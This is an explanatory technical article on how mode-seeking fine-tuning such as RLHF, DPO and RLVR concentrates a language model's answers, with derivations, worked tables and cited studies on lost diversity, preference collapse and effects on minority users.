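# What mode-seeking fine-tuning does to rare contexts and minority users

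## What mode-seeking fine-tuning is, and three ways a case can be rare

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers turn such a network into a chat assistant in two phases. Pretraining fits it to a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Post-training, which is everything after that, turns the text predictor into something that answers questions. Several post-training stages shift probability toward the answers that score highest on a reward signal. Researchers call this mode-seeking, after the mode, or peak, of a distribution. Most users benefit from it most of the time. Its effect is less clear on people who write in a nonstandard dialect, want something most users don't, or are in unusual situations where a wrong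 answer could hurt them.

### From text predictor to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the effect of post-training with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

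Training takes several stages, each with its own objective. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of each actual next token given the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to example answers. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the network learns to produce answers rather than questions.

Preference tuning starts with a person, or another AI model, comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. They usually assume that a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so A wins about 73% of the time if it scores one point higher and about 88% if it scores two points higher. The language model then samples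 answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the starting model.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker replaces the reward model. It compares the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, or runs tests on a piece of code, and returns 1 or 0. Training maximises the average of these scores.

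Recipes differ considerably in how they mix these. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 SFT examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000. Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, but RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, used nine specialists.

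The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers $y$ for each prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model as it stood before the current stage, in RLHF usually the SFT model. RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

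The objective rewards the policy for its answers to prompts drawn from the training distribution $D$, and penalises it for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence from the reference model multiplied by a coefficient β. When β is small, reward dominates, and many recent RLVR runs drop the penalty altogether. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) argues that maximising reward alone is a flawed objective for a language model because, even with perfect exploration, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie.

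### One bell curve, two peaks

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average runs over the distribution written first, so swapping the two distributions can change the value. If $p$ is a target and $q$ is the model fitted to it, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is the forward KL and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is the reverse KL.

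The standard picture of the difference, which Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, drew for a whole family of divergences, is a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. Here is a version with numbers. The target has 70% of its probability in a bell centred at −4 and 30% in a bell centred at +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only one bell is available to approximate it. Three candidates, with their divergences in natural-log units:

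| Candidate bell | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide (centre −1.6, standard deviation 3.8) | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| Narrow, on the 70% peak | 9.0 | 0.36 |
| Narrow, on the 30% peak | 21.8 | 1.2 |

Minimizing forward KL gives the wide bell, which has the same mean and variance as the whole target. Its highest point falls in the valley between the peaks, where the target is only about one-eighteenth as high as at its main peak. The wide bell still wins because forward KL averages over the target, so a bell that gives almost no probability to 30% of the target is penalized far more heavily. This is why forward KL is called "mass-covering".

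Reverse KL selects the narrow bell on the larger peak. It averages over the model, so a region the model never visits adds nothing to the sum, while probability placed in the valley costs a lot. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives the exact rule for peaks that do not overlap: covering one peak perfectly and ignoring the rest costs minus the logarithm of that peak's share. That is where 0.36 and 1.2 come from. The share that counts is total probability and not height, as Minka notes, so a broad low hump can beat a tall thin spike. ("Mode-seeking" is a slightly misleading name for this.)

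According to Minka, none of these approximations is inherently better; the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to keep. One good reason to want the narrow bell is that a model spread across the valley between the target's peaks produces samples that resemble nothing in the target. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) reports the suggestion that this explains poor image quality in models fitted by forward KL.

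Post-training uses both directions of KL. SFT minimises the forward KL from its example answers to the policy. Lambert rearranges the RLHF objective to show that it minimises the reverse KL from the policy to a target, which is the reference model reweighted toward rewarded answers. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also calls DPO mode-seeking, because it inherits the same reverse KL.

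The picture of one bell curve fitted to two peaks can mislead, though. The curve has to choose between the peaks because it has only one hump, but a language model can spread probability over any number of different answers. If the model can match the target exactly, forward and reverse KL are both zero at the same policy, and what gets lost depends on the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the textbook labels and shows that under common settings the target is itself concentrated.

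Forward KL is called "mass-covering", but it covers only the mass in the training data, so it doesn't protect everything uncommon. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for an idealised model made of several bell curves, that training on data from only some of the peaks drives the weight on all the others to zero. Lambert also warns that the usual intuition can be reversed when a policy already has one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. Forward KL may then pull probability off the old peak, while reverse KL shifts the new peak and leaves the old one alone.

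### Rare answers, rare prompts and minority users

People use "rare" for several different situations here, and we can separate them using an ordinary question like "What can I take for a headache?"

Most good replies name ibuprofen or paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States). A pretrained model also gives some probability to other replies, such as advice to drink water and lie down in a dark room, a suggestion to get an eye test, a warning that frequent painkiller use can cause headaches, a joke, or part of a forum signature. These are rare answers to a common prompt. Whether losing them harms anybody depends on what they were, and losing the plant-variety treaty that followed Bush's name, which was also a rare answer, harmed nobody.

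One user might ask about a headache in African American English (AAE), writing "My head been killing me since this morning, what can I take for it?" Another might want the advice on headache pills as a sea shanty. A third might write, "Worst headache of my life, came on in seconds, and my neck is stiff." These symptoms can be a sign of bleeding around the brain and call for an ambulance. All three prompts are rare, in the sense that few of the prompts developers trained on are like them. This may have little to do with how common they are in the world, since AAE, for example, has millions of speakers.

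In the last case, the prompt looks ordinary. A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, types "What can I take for a headache?", just as many other users do. Ibuprofen would raise his risk of a serious bleed. He is a minority user with a common prompt, and his warfarin use is hidden context, a fact that determines the best answer but is missing from the prompt. Preferences can also be hidden context. For example, a user who would rather avoid pills may send the same prompt. Even a highly capable model cannot identify these users from the prompt alone, but it can ask for more information or give an answer that covers more than one possibility.

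A case can move between these categories. If the man adds "I'm on warfarin", his hidden context becomes a rare prompt. If he adds nothing, he may still be protected by an answer such as "paracetamol, and avoid ibuprofen if you take a blood thinner". If such answers are unusual and training eliminates them, he is harmed by the loss of a rare answer. But if raters like the caveat, training makes it nearly universal, and he is better off than he was with the pretrained model. Whether concentration harms him therefore depends on which answers the reward favours.

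### Concentration happens within a prompt

In the RLHF objective, the reward and penalty are both inside the bracket for a single prompt $x$. The policy has a separate distribution over answers for each prompt, and each distribution sums to one. So if one answer to the headache question loses probability, other answers to that question must gain it, and no probability can move between that question and its AAE version.

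A prompt's frequency affects only the weight on its bracket in the formula. If the plain question is a thousand times as common in $D$ as the AAE version, its bracket counts a thousand times as much in the total, but multiplying a bracket by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximises it. If the policy could set its answers to each prompt independently, the best policy for the AAE version would therefore be the same whether that version made up one prompt in a hundred or one in a million. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) accordingly writes the optimal policy separately for each prompt, with a separate normalising constant for each.

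*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) contains an extreme example. One hard prompt carries a reward, and every other prompt has a reward of zero. The exact optimum changes the answers to the hard prompt and matches the original model everywhere else. (A prompt that never occurs in $D$ has no bracket at all, so the objective leaves its answers undetermined.)

Mode-seeking training favours common answers to a prompt over rare ones. This alone doesn't imply that it harms users with rare prompts or users who are themselves rare. Such harm is possible, but the argument for it needs a further step, and there are at least three plausible ones.

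One is shared parameters. A real policy uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so an update made on the plain headache question also changes how the model answers the AAE version and the stiff neck question. This makes frequency matter, because common prompts supply most of the updates and finite training may settle on a compromise that suits them. Whether the spillover helps or harms is an open question, since it can also carry sound medical advice over to prompts in a dialect.

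Another problem is a faulty reward signal. If the people who made the comparisons saw few prompts in African American English (AAE), the reward model has little data on them and may give its top score to a condescending or wrong answer. A pretrained model might have produced that answer occasionally, but the tuned model concentrates on it and produces it nearly every time. When the reward is sound, the same concentration is useful, because someone who reports a sudden, violent headache with a stiff neck should get consistently good advice.

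The remaining step, averaging over users, is the one that affects the man on warfarin. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who is asking. When raters disagree because their needs differ, a standard reward model still has to fit one score per answer, so a minority who type the same prompt as everyone else get the ranking that suits the majority. This can happen even with honest raters and flawless optimisation. Collecting more comparisons on the plain headache question wouldn't help the man on warfarin, because it would only estimate the average more precisely.

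## How the training objective concentrates probability on a few answers

For each prompt, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective can be derived exactly. How strongly that policy concentrates probability on a few answers depends on how probable each answer was under the reference model, how far apart the scores are, and how small β is.

### The best policy for one prompt

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is then

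$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominator doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into a proper distribution:

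$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. It cancels, though, when we compare two answers $a$ and $b$:

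$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* bases most of its analysis on how training changes the odds between two answers. The odds after training are the reference model's odds multiplied by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, the factor is above $10^{43}$.

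A gap of 0.1 is tiny. Under the usual assumption about judges, it means that they pick the better answer 52.5% of the time. (When such a gap reflects a split among raters, the exponential can turn a slim majority into near-unanimity, which researchers call preference collapse.)

The headache question from earlier shows what happens with more than two answers. The scores and starting probabilities here are invented:

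| Reply | Score | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take ibuprofen | 0.8 | 60% | 63.3% | 73.2% | 0.07% |
| Drink water and lie down | 0.7 | 30% | 28.6% | 13.5% | almost 0 |
| Take paracetamol, and avoid ibuprofen if you take a blood thinner | 0.9 | 4% | 4.7% | 13.3% | 99.93% |
| A joke | 0.2 | 6% | 3.5% | 0.02% | almost 0 |

At β = 0.1 the ibuprofen reply gains probability even though it isn't the best one, because it started out 15 times as likely as the paracetamol reply. At β = 0.01 the starting probabilities hardly matter, and the reply that was rarest at first ends up with nearly all the probability. If the raters had scored that reply 0.7, the same setting would have left it with almost no probability.

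The two replies are equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the log of the starting odds, which here means β = 0.1/log 15, or about 0.037. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a toy policy with 100 possible answers. Two of its peaks had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the higher-reward peak was less likely under the reference model. By the formula, the higher-reward peak should become the more likely one once β drops below about 0.132, and in the experiment this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. A small β therefore heavily favours whichever answer scores highest, even if it is rare, while common answers win when β is large or the scores tie.

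### When several answers tie

In RLVR, the checker normally gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so the reward gap between two correct answers is zero and the last term of the ratio drops out. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

A reference model might solve a maths problem by a common method 45% of the time and by an unusual method 3% of the time, and get it wrong otherwise. At β = 0.1, the best policy is almost always right, and it uses the common method 94% of the time and the unusual one 6%. The unusual method's share has doubled. But GX-Chen and colleagues object that it can never catch up, even though it is just as good, because no choice of β changes the 15-to-1 ratio between the two.

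Training can also leave a policy more lopsided than the optimum. Suppose a very simple policy has one adjustable score per answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the policy is trained by exact gradient ascent on average reward with no KL penalty, each correct answer's score rises at a rate proportional to that answer's current probability, so the common method's score at first rises 15 times as fast as the rare method's. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the odds between the methods have grown from 15 to 1 to about 145 to 1. This extra concentration does not increase the reward, since every mixture of correct answers scores the same. With a KL penalty, long enough training would bring the odds back to 15 to 1. This fits with how *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*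 (2026) explains collapse. It attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising expected reward itself, and treats the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues probably shows this overshoot. They prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with a range of β values and random seeds. All but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which was already the more likely answer before training. Runs with their modified reward, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, often kept both numbers. They present the collapse as support for their theory, but the theory predicts only that the original odds between 1 and 2 should survive. Unless those odds were already extreme, a run that has stopped producing 2s has gone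 past its optimum.

### Why "reverse KL is mode-seeking" is an imprecise diagnosis

RLHF concentrates probability on a few answers because its optimal policy, $\pi^*$, is itself concentrated. People often blame the reverse KL, which appears in two places in the problem but causes the concentration in neither. As the penalty, it keeps the policy close to the reference model, so giving it more weight makes the policy less concentrated. As the distance from the policy to $\pi^*$, it has little effect when the model is flexible enough to match $\pi^*$.

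One way to check this is to swap the penalty for its mass-covering counterpart, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for that objective too:

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. As β shrinks, $\Lambda$ has to move down toward the highest reward, which makes the denominator tiny for the top answer and leaves it ordinary for the rest. Tied answers again keep their original odds. For a prompt with just two answers, equally likely at first and 0.1 apart in reward, the odds in favour of the better one come out as follows:

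| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | over $10^{43}$ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

Probability concentrates on a few answers in both columns, so switching to forward KL doesn't guarantee that a policy covers its good answers. According to the final version of the paper, the regulariser (the penalty) determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises.

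The paper also argues that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and only secondarily on the type of KL. The table suggests that this somewhat understates the effect of the type of KL, because an answer that turns up once in 200 samples will still reach some users, while one that turns up once in $10^{43}$ will effectively never appear.

The labels can also mislead because the gradient of reward minus a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so results about fitting bell curves by forward KL don't carry over. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt, may have estimated the forward KL in practice when its designers meant to use the reverse.

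### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

One objection is that none of this can be collapse, because the exponential is always positive, so $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every answer that the reference model does. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this argument formally in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train a reward model against a generator that learns to slip faulty steps into mathematical reasoning, and they penalise both for drifting from their starting points. In an appendix, they derive the same $\pi^*$ and conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

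The proof is correct, but its standard for variety is too weak to be useful. Any policy that ends in a softmax gives every answer some probability, before and after training, with or without a penalty, so both varied and repetitive models meet the standard. What users see depends on how small those probabilities are. In the setup of Juneja and colleagues, the generator gets a reward of 1 for an error the reward model misses and 0 for one it catches, and the KL penalty and a separate bonus for randomness each have a weight of 0.01. By the formula, an error that is always missed should end up about $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely as an equally plausible one that is always caught. Juneja and colleagues concede in a remark after the proof that the policy concentrates on the best actions as the coefficient goes to zero.

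Common sampling settings often eliminate answers that fine-tuning has already made unlikely. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the most likely next tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and sets the probability of the rest to zero.

The objection has some merit when the probabilities are merely low. A more specific prompt or a little further training might bring back an answer with a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

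### An early case of mistaken blame

The formulas describe an optimum, so researchers have to measure how much variety real assistants lose and at which stage. One early account attributed the loss to the wrong stage.

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post from the AI company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's pretrained model davinci with text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version. When prompted with "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same response every time, that there was no single answer to the question, and it often assigned more than 99% of the probability to one next token. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, it put much more probability on 97 than on other numbers, while davinci spread probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42.

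The post originally had "due to RLHF" in its title, but its author added a correction after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had said publicly only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" training method. The observations still stand, but they aren't evidence that RLHF is needed to produce the behaviour. The correction notes that models trained with RLHF do seem to show it too.

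The post also tested the obvious remedy, raising the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At 1.4 the answers barely changed. At 1.9 they stayed close to the "no one answer" template until they became incoherent.

The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests why. If temperature acted on whole answers, $\pi^*$ would become proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/T}e^{r(y)/(\beta T)}$. This weakens the effect of the reward, as intended, but it also flattens the reference model's distribution, which keeps gibberish unlikely. Undoing a tenfold cut in β would take a temperature of 10, at which a string of gibberish that had been a million times less likely than a sentence would be only four times less likely.

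### Which stage loses the variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could examine the stages much more closely because they studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage. Three lines of models start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, and its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its training data comes from more sources. Both go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

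The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing. They converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the distances between pairs. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
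| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the Think line's loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even though SFT has a mass-covering objective, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to any answer in its training data. That data came from two similar teacher models, and the model became about as narrow as they were. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced diversity much more in the Instruct line than in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because the Think line had little diversity left to lose by then.

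The study's design can't fully separate the effects of the training method from those of the data. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, so the 38% is the net result of a collapse and a partial recovery.

RL-Zero's 93% is compatible with the theory, even though the paper reports that it used no KL penalty (β = 0). When correct answers tie, an objective without a penalty scores giving one of them the same as giving many, so it doesn't require narrowing. Another possible explanation is that most of the RL-Zero models had not changed much. They solved 50 to 61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model. When another model compared their stories with the base model's, theirs won about half the time.

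One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, is a better test. Its first-try success rate on a set of Python problems rose from under 2% to 66.5%, and the overall variety of its answers rose slightly. However, its correct programs were more similar to one another than the base model's few correct ones.

Other evidence on the reinforcement learning stage is mixed:

- In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, although accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%.
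- *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) followed OLMo 2, the previous generation of the same family, with a measure of how surprising each new answer is given the ones before it. Variety fell at every stage, from base to SFT to DPO to RLVR.
- *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) trained models on GSM8K in different ways. GRPO narrowed their answers, while fine-tuning on a model's own outputs widened them, which is the reverse of what a simple mode-seeking story predicts. The paper warns that some of the widening may only be a larger assortment of wrong answers.
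- In a chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B cut variety of meaning by only about an eighth, from 0.220 to 0.193, and variety of wording went up.

Olmo 3 also shows this split between meaning and wording. On story prompts, the Think line's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A user who compares a few replies may therefore see different wording each time and not notice that the content has converged.

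Turning off the Think models' reasoning restored little variety except in summarisation, where quality dropped sharply. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes from the weights rather than the format of the answer.

### Removing errors and narrowing among correct answers

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of variety is acceptable. To see how much of the loss came from removing mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. Any fall in variety among the correct answers is real narrowing.

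The share of lost variety that came from narrowing among correct answers differed widely by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, and 57 to 64% in mathematics. On two sets of programming problems it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the loss there came from errors disappearing. The base model's correct answers didn't vary much either. On GSM8K they amounted to about 1.7 distinct answers in effect, compared with between 1.3 and 1.6 for the final models.

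Narrowing the range of answers makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so the smaller gain hardly matters to someone who asks once.

The results on TruthfulQA are more worrying. Many people believe false answers to its questions, so the common answer is often wrong and the right one is rare. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct, while on GSM8K it stayed at about 95%. We would expect this pattern if post-training removes uncommon answers whether or not they are true. However, neither model line was trained to correct these particular misconceptions, and a better reward might have made correct answers more likely.

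The split can't be made for questions with no agreed answer. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the Think line's answers lost 78% of their variety, yet judges still preferred them to the base model's more than nine times out of ten. On a separate measure, the Think line's answers to the same prompt contradicted one another nearly as much as the base model's did, while the Instruct line's answers contradicted one another less. Karouzos and colleagues can't say whether the contradictions are a range of viewpoints or plain inconsistency, and their measures don't show whose views disappeared.

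### Fine-tuning can also restore variety

All these comparisons use the base model as the standard, which may not be the right one. If 70% of people would answer yes to a question and 30% no, a model should arguably give each answer at those same rates, whatever its base model did.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the probability that two independent model answers to the same prompt match by the same probability for human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much. In the 70–30 example, two people's answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If a model answers yes 95% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.905, so the ratio is 1.56.

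Researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey, and described a demographic group in each prompt. Three began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to 1. Two of the four models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did and two wrote less varied ones, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

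The researchers then used ordinary SFT to train each model on real human answers. Beyond roughly 3,000 survey examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. On the programming task, the models also moved toward the human level, some from above and others from below. Training on small amounts of data could make a model worse, though. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.2 on one American survey before it came back down.

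A theorem explains the long-run result. The model's and the humans' chances of agreement differ by at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If SFT reduces that divergence to 0.01, they differ by at most 0.1. With limited data, SFT may leave the model's chance of agreement too high or too low, depending on where the model started and what it is learning.

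SFT made Olmo 3's Think line much narrower and the survey models broader, using the same loss function, because the training examples contained different things.

A model can match the variety in people's answers without matching the answers themselves. If it answers yes 30% of the time when people answer yes 70% of the time, the ratio of its variety to theirs is still exactly 1, even though the majority and minority views are swapped. The method also needs many answers from the people it is meant to represent. Skobelev and colleagues scored only combinations of question and group with at least 60 respondents, which leaves out the smallest groups.

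## How a majority preference can crowd out a minority one

Suppose a hundred people ask a chat assistant "What can I take for a headache?" Seventy want the name of a painkiller (answer A). The other thirty prefer to avoid pills and want a suggestion to drink water and lie down in a dark room (answer B). Because they all type the same words, the model has one distribution over answers for all of them, and training determines how much probability B gets.

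### From votes to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparisons. It is the assumption about judges described earlier, that A beats B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Training a reward model runs the formula backwards. If A wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with B, the best-fitting reward gap is

$$r_A-r_B=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

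A 70% share gives a gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85. An even split gives 0, and a 90% share gives 2.2.

At the optimum, RLHF multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e^{0.85/\beta}$, or $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the probability that remains for B. Its last column uses the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derived for a forward-KL penalty.

| Reference model, A to B | β | B's share, reverse-KL penalty | B's share, forward-KL penalty |
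| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–50 | 1 | 30% | 32% |
| 50–50 | 0.1 | 0.02% | 5.6% |
| 90–10 | 1 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 10–90 | 1 | 79% | 73% |

If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 1, fine-tuning with the usual penalty reproduces the voters' 70–30 split exactly. At β = 0.1, the policy gives answer B about once in 4,800 replies. If the reference model already favors painkillers 90–10, B falls to 4.5% of replies even at β = 1, because the model's 9-to-1 odds are multiplied by the voters' 7-to-3 odds, giving 21 to 1.

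In the bottom row, the reference model favors B, which benefits the minority. But with the same reference model at β = 0.1, B would get only 0.2%.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where a model practically ignores the minority. Other researchers had attributed the bias to reward models that were too simple to express varied preferences or that overfit a small set of labels. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias persists even with a perfect reward model. The table above assumes such a model, since its reward gap encodes the 70–30 split exactly.

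They also show that other f-divergences, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL, don't remove the bias. The reference model's odds still multiply the result. Most of these measures also fail to reproduce the vote even when the reference model favors neither answer and β = 1, which is why the forward-KL column starts at 32% instead of 30%. But at β = 0.1, a forward-KL penalty would still give B in one reply out of 18.

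Full collapse, where the probability of B is exactly zero, occurs only in the limiting cases where the reference model never gives B or there is no penalty. Without a penalty, a 51% majority is enough to eliminate B.

Xiao and colleagues report that the extreme case occurs in practice. They sampled two answers to each prompt from the open models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model often gave one of the pair nearly all of their combined probability. The reward models' preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that answer length is responsible, which seems right, since 20 extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, make an answer about a million times less likely. But this makes the measurement weak evidence about opinions, because two wordings of the same advice could also differ by a factor of a million. Advice such as "Take a painkiller"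 can be worded in thousands of ways, and its share of the distribution is the sum over all of them.

The 70–30 target is also debatable. Xiao and colleagues favor it, and replace the KL penalty with a term whose optimum equals the vote shares. But a policy that matches the vote gives only 58% of users, on average, the answer they prefer, while a policy that always gives A satisfies 70%. Matching raises the minority's chance of getting its preferred answer from 0 to 30% and lowers the majority's from 100% to 70%. Under matching, a user who wants B can ask again, and would see it after three or four tries on average.

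The motivating example is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish based on how many customers want each. A single reply could state the share who want each one.

### Disagreement in real preference data

Merging annotators' labels often removes part of the minority's judgments before they reach the reward model. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had been public only with merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, the figure was 24%.

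The researchers read a sample of the disagreements and found causes that often overlapped. Length played a part in about four in ten, and an ambiguous prompt in about one in five. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. So some of the disagreement comes from mistakes that one annotator noticed and another missed, but most of it reflects differences in what people want.

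Developers commonly train on the majority vote for each pair. If five annotators from our hundred judge each comparison, A wins the vote 84% of the time. This raises the reward gap from 0.85 to about 1.64, and at β = 0.1 answer B drops from one reply in 4,800 to one in 13 million. The public release of HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with high disagreement.

Annotator selection can have a similar effect. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that OpenAI, when screening annotators for InstructGPT, marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

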